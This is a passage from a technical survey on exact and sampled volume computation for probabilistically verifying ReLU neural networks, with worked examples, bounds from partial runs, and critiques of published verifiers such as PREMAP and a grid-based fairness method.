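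Sampling also depends on how the polytope is described. Each step of the walk has to find where a line leaves the polytope, which is a simple calculation with inequalities but requires linear programming with vertices. Chalkis, Emiris and Fisikopoulos (2019), in *A practical algorithm for volume estimation based on billiard trajectories*, report that one earlier sampling program handles hundreds of dimensions with inequalities, but that such programs don't get beyond about dimension 15 with vertices. For cross-polytopes, Bruns and Ichim found that Normaliz computed the exact volume in dimension 20 in less time than a published sampling run had taken in dimension 18.

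A verifier that needs a proof cannot use these estimates. Random-walk theory guarantees a small error with high probability, but only after a number of steps that Ge and colleagues consider almost infeasible even in low dimensions. PolyVest takes far fewer steps, so its intervals describe how much repeated runs vary and would not reveal an error that all the runs share. If a verifier only has to estimate what share of a box violates the property, to within a percentage point, it can run the network on 10,000 random inputs without a polytope program.

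For metric polytopes too large for exact computation, Avis and colleagues used Volesti, a newer sampling package, and averaged 20 runs for each. They first tested it on polytopes with known volumes. For seven points, the average was $3.90 \cdot 10^{-7}$, compared with an exact volume of about $3.895 \cdot 10^{-7}$. They then estimated volumes for up to 25 points, where the polytope has dimension 300.

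Some of the larger estimates were much less reliable. For 20 points, in dimension 190, the highest estimate from the 20 runs was more than 2,600 times the lowest. The averages for 20 and 21 points also violate an inequality between the two volumes that Avis and colleagues had proved, so at least one of the averages must be wrong. For 25 points the runs agreed well again, with the highest estimate about a third above the lowest.

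They wanted to find out when the metric polytope becomes larger than the elliptope, a curved body with a known volume, and rough estimates were enough for most sizes. With 12 points the elliptope is about four times as large as the metric polytope, and with 14 points the metric polytope is about twelve times as large as the elliptope. With 13 points the average of the runs puts the metric polytope slightly above the elliptope, but the lowest run puts it below.

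## Adding up the violating regions of a ReLU network

A verifier needs the total volume of all the places where a network misbehaves. For an input set $I$, usually a box, the computation has four steps:

1. List the linear regions inside $I$, each with its inequalities and its affine function.
2. Add the inequality for the violated property to each region's list.
3. Compute the volume of each resulting polytope, recording 0 if it is empty or flat.
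4. Add up the volumes and divide by the volume of $I$.

For step 1, we can start with $I$ as a single piece and go through the neurons layer by layer. On each piece, we solve two LPs to find the smallest and largest values of the neuron's weighted sum. If these have opposite signs, the neuron cuts the piece in two. In the small network, this produces the four triangles. Vincent and Schwager's program instead moves from region to region across shared facets.

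Some properties fix an input at a single value, so $I$ is flat and has volume 0. We then substitute that value and work with the remaining inputs. This removes the same coordinate from $I$ and every region, so the share is still correct.

### Shared boundaries and overlapping pieces

Neighbouring regions both contain the wall between them, because their inequalities are non-strict. This overlap does not change the total volume, since there are finitely many walls and each has volume 0.

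A neuron whose weighted sum is zero throughout a region can make a program count that region twice. In the extended network with a second layer, the extra neuron receives only zeros in the left triangle. Its inequality holds there whether we call the neuron on or off, so a program that lists on/off patterns finds this triangle twice. The areas of the regions then add up to $5/4$ instead of 1. The program can avoid this by always treating such a neuron as off in that region.

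Overlaps also arise when a property has several parts. Suppose the small network must satisfy a second requirement, that $x-y$ stays below $1/2$. In the right triangle, the inputs that break the first requirement form the trapezoid, with area $3/16$, and those that break the second form a smaller triangle inside the trapezoid, with area $1/16$. Adding the two areas gives $1/4$, the area of the whole right triangle, even though a quarter of it satisfies both requirements.

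We can avoid counting overlaps more than once by making the pieces disjoint, so that the second piece contains only inputs that satisfy the first requirement and break the second, and so on. It is often easier to compute the total volume of the acceptable inputs and subtract it from the volume of $I$. The acceptable inputs satisfy every requirement, so they form a single polytope in each region. For a classifier with $K$ classes, this approach replaces up to $K-1$ overlapping polytopes per region with one.

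### What a partial run proves

We don't have to finish the sum to learn something from it. Let $R$ be the total volume of the regions processed so far and $V_R$ the violating volume found in them. The unprocessed regions could be entirely acceptable or entirely violating, so the full violating volume $V$ satisfies

$$V_R \ \le\ V \ \le\ V_R + \mathrm{vol}(I) - R.$$

The table follows one run on the small network.

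| Region just processed | $R$ | $V_R$ | Bounds on the violating share |
|---|---|---|---|
| both neurons off | 1/4 | 0 | 0 to 3/4 |
| both neurons on | 1/2 | 3/16 | 3/16 to 11/16 |
| only the second on | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| only the first on | 1 | 5/16 | exactly 5/16 |

After two regions, we already know that more than 18% of the inputs violate the property. If at most 10% may violate it, the verifier can stop and reject the network.

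Accepting a network takes longer than rejecting it, because to prove that at most 10% of the inputs violate the property, we must find acceptable inputs that fill at least 90% of $I$. We can reject the network once we have found violations that fill just over 10%. Processing large regions first helps in both cases.

The upper bound requires the volumes of the regions as well as of their violating parts. The region volumes can also be used to check the enumeration at the end of the run. If the regions don't overlap and their exact volumes add up to the volume of $I$, the enumeration cannot have missed any region with positive volume.

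### How many facets a region has

A generic region is a simple polytope given by its inequalities, so signed decomposition suits it. The time to compute its volume depends mainly on how many of those inequalities are needed to define the region.

For a network with one hidden layer, we can calculate the average. Suppose $n$ neurons define hyperplanes in general position in $d$ dimensions. They divide the space into $\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$ regions. Each hyperplane is itself divided by the other $n-1$ into $\sum_{j=1}^{d} \binom{n-1}{j-1}$ pieces, and every piece is a facet of two regions. Since $n\binom{n-1}{j-1} = j\binom{n}{j}$, the average number of facets is

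$$\frac{2\sum_{j=1}^{d} j\binom{n}{j}}{\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}} \ <\ 2d.$$

With two inputs and 20 neurons the average is 3.8, and it stays below 4 however many neurons we add. (Regions at the edge of the input box also have some of the box's sides as facets.)

Deeper networks are harder to analyse. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove that regions have at most $3d-1$ facets on average in networks with one hidden layer and in deeper networks with two inputs. In experiments, they also found few facets per region, both before and during training. They call a region "simple" if it has fewer facets than half the number of neurons, which is unrelated to the usual meaning of having $d$ facets at every vertex. Their explanation is that a region gains facets only if several later neurons cut it and their hyperplanes cross inside it,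 and that most regions are too small for this to happen often.

Fan and colleagues count facets by shooting random rays from a point inside the region and recording which hyperplane each ray hits first. This can miss small facets, so a volume program should use the LP test for redundancy instead. Regions tend to have few facets, but there are exceptions. Fan and colleagues construct a network whose first layer forms a cone with $n$ facets and whose second layer slices that cone repeatedly, so that the average number of facets per region approaches $n$.

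If a region has $3d-1$ facets and the violated property adds one more, it has $3d$ facets. By McMullen's theorem it then has at most 132 vertices in dimension 5 and tens of thousands in dimension 10, so computing the volume of one region is usually a small job for up to about ten inputs. In two or three dimensions the choice of algorithm hardly matters, and starting a program can take longer than running it. If the program is started separately for each region and each start takes a hundredth of a second, a million regions require almost three hours of startup time alone.

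### How many regions there are

The total time is the number of regions times the average time per region, and the number of regions is usually the main problem. One hidden layer with 100 neurons and ten inputs can produce up to $1.9 \cdot 10^{13}$ regions. At a thousandth of a second per region, computing the sum would take about 600 years. Trained networks tend to have far fewer regions than the maximum, but this isn't guaranteed in advance.

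Published times for exact methods can make small networks look harder than they are. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, ran an exact program by Matoba and Fleuret on a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons that assigns a vehicle to one of four parking lots. The program took about 53 minutes for each lot. With all 20 neurons in one layer, such a network has at most 211 regions, each a polygon. Adding up 211 areas takes very little computation, so the 53 minutes are probably due to how the program searches.

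For larger networks we need to avoid visiting every region. A verifier can skip parts of the input space where bounds on the output rule out a violation, or cover many regions with one polytope.

### Exact volumes as a final check

Zhang and colleagues take the second approach. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum $h$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$ over a box. Its output is at most $u(h-l)/(u-l)$, the line that joins the ends of the ReLU's graph on $[l, u]$. Replacing the neurons with such lines gives a linear bound on the whole network.

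In the small network, both weighted sums range from $-1$ to $1$. The neurons' outputs are at most $(x+y)/2$ and $(x-y+1)/2$, so the network's output is at most $x + 1/2$. This bound guarantees an output of at most $1/2$ only where $x \le 0$, and that part of the input domain has no area.

We now split on the first neuron. Where it is off, the bound guarantees the property for $x \le y$, the left triangle, which has area $1/4$. Where it is on, the bound becomes $(3x+y-1)/2$ and guarantees the property on a triangle with corners $(0,1)$, $(1/3,1)$ and $(1/2,1/2)$, which has area $1/12$. The two triangles have a total area of $1/3$, so at least a third of the square satisfies the property. Splitting on the second neuron as well makes the bounds exact and gives the full $11/16$.

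The program can split the input box instead of a neuron. Each polytope is then a smaller box with one cut for each output requirement, however many neurons the network has.

The verdict depends on the exact total volume of these polytopes. To avoid computing it after every split, the program first estimates the total from random points. The estimate could be too high, so once it reaches the required proportion $p$, the program calls an exact volume routine to confirm it.

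Two worked examples illustrate the final check. For the parking network on the unit square, with $p = 0.95$, two polytopes cover 95.2% of the inputs. For a collision-avoidance network that advises pilots, with $p = 0.9$, six polytopes cover 90.8%. These polytopes are three-dimensional because the property fixes one of the network's four inputs. Reaching the target coverage took 0.9 seconds for the parking network and 5.6 seconds for the collision-avoidance network. Zhang and colleagues don't time the volume step separately, but its running time should be negligible for so few polytopes in two and three dimensions.

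The estimates use 10,000 random points. For a proportion of 95%, their standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, which is as large as the margin in the parking example, so these estimates could not have settled that case, but the exact volume does.

Qhull computes the volumes with an exact formula but in floating-point arithmetic, so they contain rounding error. The margins are 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points, and a rounding error of the usual size could not change either verdict.

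The same work covers much larger networks, including an image classifier with 784 inputs and six layers of 100 neurons. For these, Zhang and colleagues report only coverage estimates from sampling. When every pixel may change, the polytopes have 784 dimensions, far more than any exact volume program can handle.

### What happens without the exact check

The 2025 journal version of *PREMAP* prints a different algorithm, which no longer calls the exact routine. It returns "true" as soon as the estimated volume reaches $p$ times the estimated volume of the input set. However, the soundness proof still assumes that the algorithm returns "true" only if the exact volume is large enough. The printed algorithm does not guarantee this, so the proof does not apply to it.

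The gap can also make a "false" answer wrong. Even when the polytopes fill the acceptable set, an estimate that is too low would reject a network that meets the requirement.

This may be only an error in the printed algorithm, since the text elsewhere describes the guarantees as exact. But with $p = 0.9$, the three examples reach 90.8%, 90.0% and 90.0%. If the last two are estimates from 10,000 points, their standard error is 0.3 percentage points and the true shares could easily be below 90%.

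The stopping rule makes this more likely. The program tests an estimate after every split and stops at the first one that passes, so it tends to stop when random error has raised the estimate. A statistically valid version would draw new points after stopping and require the new estimate to exceed the threshold by a margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 99.9% confidence with 10,000 new points requires an estimate of at least 91.9%.

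If a statistical guarantee is enough, running the network on random inputs is simpler. It also estimates the full share of acceptable inputs, not just the part that the polytopes cover.

Restoring the exact check would not take long. The largest of the three examples is a controller for landing a spacecraft, with eight inputs, three output requirements and 120 polytopes. If the program splits on inputs, each polytope has at most 19 facets and 1,729 vertices. At the speed Enge measured for a random 10-dimensional polytope, finding all the vertices and applying Lawrence's formula would take less than two minutes, compared with the more than seven minutes it took to build the polytopes.

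### A fairness verifier that uses a grid

Other verifiers weight inputs by how often they occur. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) measures how often a network's decision would change if only a person's race or sex were different, for networks with three or four hidden layers of 8 neurons.

The method fixes the protected feature at one value and lists the polytopes of inputs that the network accepts. It repeats this for the other value, then intersects every polytope in the first list with every polytope in the second. Subtracting the total volume of the intersections from the total volume of the first list gives the volume of inputs accepted only with the first value. This avoids computing the difference of two polytopes, which is usually not convex.

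Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues divide the input space into a grid to weight the inputs. They cut each polytope along the grid, compute the volume of each piece with Qhull, and multiply it by the probability density at that grid point. They chose this method because direct integration was too slow in more than two dimensions.

The result is approximate unless the density is constant on each cell. For the small network with density $2x$, the exact probability of a violation is $25/48$, or 52.1%. Using the density at the centre of each cell, the method gives $15/32$, or 46.9%, with a $2 \times 2$ grid and $33/64$, or 51.6%, with a $4 \times 4$ grid. The volumes are exact in both cases, so the whole error comes from approximating the density. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues call the loss of precision small but do not bound it, so the final number is not proved.

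The weighting greatly affects the result. On a dataset about income, the first set of smaller networks had an average unweighted difference of 0.293, but a weighted difference of only 0.039. Most of the volume where the decision depended on race consisted of inputs that rarely occur.

The grid limits the method to very few input features. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues report results on two datasets, which have two and three continuous features. A third dataset has 11, which would require $10^{11}$ cells with ten intervals per feature. They suggest replacing Qhull with Lawrence's algorithm, which would compute the volume of each piece faster but leave the number of pieces unchanged. Their other suggestion, a polynomial density, is more promising because it removes the grid.

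### Weighted model integration

Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, describe a general framework for such problems. They write the network, the property and the input distribution as one logical formula with linear inequalities. Each ReLU becomes an if-then-else condition. A solver finds every consistent assignment of true or false to the conditions, and each assignment defines a polytope. Weighted model integration sums the integrals of the density over these polytopes.

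With a uniform density on the small network, this is the sum over the four triangles. The framework also covers random forests and properties that compare two inputs, such as monotonicity. For example, an income classifier should never give a lower score to someone with a higher wage. For a network with three inputs and two hidden layers of 8 neurons, Morettin and colleagues found that a monotonicity requirement failed on about 20% of the input volume, although the network's accuracy was 90%. However, comparing two inputs adds dimensions, and the number of dimensions doubles if the property lets all the features differ.

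They attribute the running time to the same two factors as above, the number of polytopes and the time per integral. Their experiments address only the first. They use a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons and only three inputs, so that each integral is fast to compute. For each of 100 test points, the verifier determines whether the classification changes with probability above 10% within a distance $\varepsilon$.

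Bounds on the weighted sums show which neurons cannot switch near the test point, so the solver needs to consider only one state for each of them. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, using these bounds reduced the average time from 276 to 71 seconds. The verifier can also divide the problem into up to 16 parts and stop once the partial sum exceeds the threshold. The table gives average times in seconds.

| $\varepsilon$ | Robust points, undivided | Non-robust points, undivided | Non-robust, parts in random order | Non-robust, parts ordered by sampling |
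|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 624 | 394 | 469 |
| 0.15 | 50 | 2,105 | 1,240 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 5,067 | 3,651 | 2,744 |

Dividing the problem helped with non-robust points, where the verifier can stop early, but made almost no difference for robust ones. The verifier uses only the lower bound from the partial sum, which lets it reject a point early but not accept one early. Adding the upper bound would save little, because the verifier would still have to cover 90% of the probability before accepting a robust point.

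Without the division, each point in the hardest group took well over an hour, even with three inputs and 96 neurons. The choice of program for computing the integrals therefore matters. Morettin and colleagues name their solver, SA-WMI-PA, but not the integrator inside it. *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023) reports tests of the same solver with LattE integrale, so the verifier probably uses LattE too. *SMT-based Weighted Model Integration with Structure Awareness* (2022), which introduced the solver, describes integration as a remaining obstacle to larger problems.

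LattE may be unnecessary for these experiments. Morettin and colleagues describe the input distribution with a decision tree that assigns a constant density to each of its boxes. Every integral is then a volume times a constant, so any exact volume program could compute it. The tree adapts its boxes to the data, so it needs far fewer than a regular grid.

### Boxes instead of polytopes

More recently, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid polytope volumes in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* by dividing the input space into boxes and using linear bounds to prove that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability that the network is safe, and 1 minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The method repeatedly divides the undecided box with the highest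 probability until the total probability of the undecided boxes is below a chosen $\varepsilon$.

These are the bounds of a partial run, with boxes instead of linear regions. To place the cuts well, Li and colleagues sample points near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and fit a regression tree to them. The samples affect only where the cuts go, so an unlucky sample slows the method without making its bounds incorrect. Li and colleagues report that the method is up to ten times as fast as basic subdivision.

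Boxes are particularly convenient when the inputs are independent and normally distributed, because the probability of a box is then a product of one-dimensional probabilities. A general polytope has no such formula. The method also works for networks that don't use ReLU.

Boxes fit slanted boundaries badly. In the small network, the violating set has two slanted edges inside the square. If the square is divided into equal smaller squares, reducing the undecided area below 0.001 requires a side of $1/512$ and leaves 256 undecided squares along those edges, even with perfect bounds on every box. Three polytopes give the exact area. In $d$ dimensions, making the interval ten times narrower requires about $10^{d-1}$ times as many boxes along a slanted boundary. Boxes are a good choice when a rough interval is enough, but polytopes are better when the threshold is close to the true share.

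### Real numbers and deployed networks

All these volumes are for a network that uses exact real arithmetic. A deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so an input close to the boundary of a violating region can end up on the other side. Converting the stored weights to fractions does not solve this, because the rounding happens while the network runs.

We can still get a proved result for the deployed network if we can bound its error. Let $e_l$ be the largest possible error in the outputs of layer $l$, and let $r_l$ be the largest error from rounding within that layer. A ReLU never increases an error, so

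$$e_l \ \le\ \lVert W^l \rVert_\infty\, e_{l-1} + r_l,$$

where $\lVert W^l \rVert_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. If this gives a final error of at most $\eta$, every input with a real-number output of at least $1/2 + \eta$ is a violation in the deployed network, and every input below $1/2 - \eta$ is acceptable. Computing the violating volume for both thresholds therefore brackets the deployed network's share.

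For the small network and a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, the violating area is

$$V(t) = \frac{(1-t)^2}{2} + \frac{1-t^2}{4}.$$

Near $t = 1/2$, an error of $\eta$ changes the area by about $0.75\,\eta$. With 32-bit numbers, $\eta$ is well below a millionth and the effect is negligible. If coarser arithmetic raises $\eta$ to $0.01$, the violating share is between 30.5% and 32.0%. Rounding errors can grow much more in a deep network with large weights, so a verifier should calculate $\eta$ for each network. If deployment converts the weights to a format with fewer bits, the verifier should start from the converted weights.

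The inputs are also discrete. Suppose $x$ and $y$ can only be multiples of $1/4$. Then 12 of the 25 possible inputs violate the property, which is 48%, compared with 31.25% by area. The share is higher because many of these 12 points lie on the edges of the violating set, which have no area.

A finer grid reduces this effect in the plane, but the effect returns in high dimensions. For example, if each of an image's 784 pixels may change by up to two brightness levels in either direction, each pixel has five possible values, two of which are at the ends of its range. The proportion of possible images with no pixel at an end is $(3/5)^{784}$, or about $10^{-174}$. Almost all the images therefore lie on the surface of the input box. Because that surface has volume 0, the violating share of the volume can be very different from the violating share of the images.
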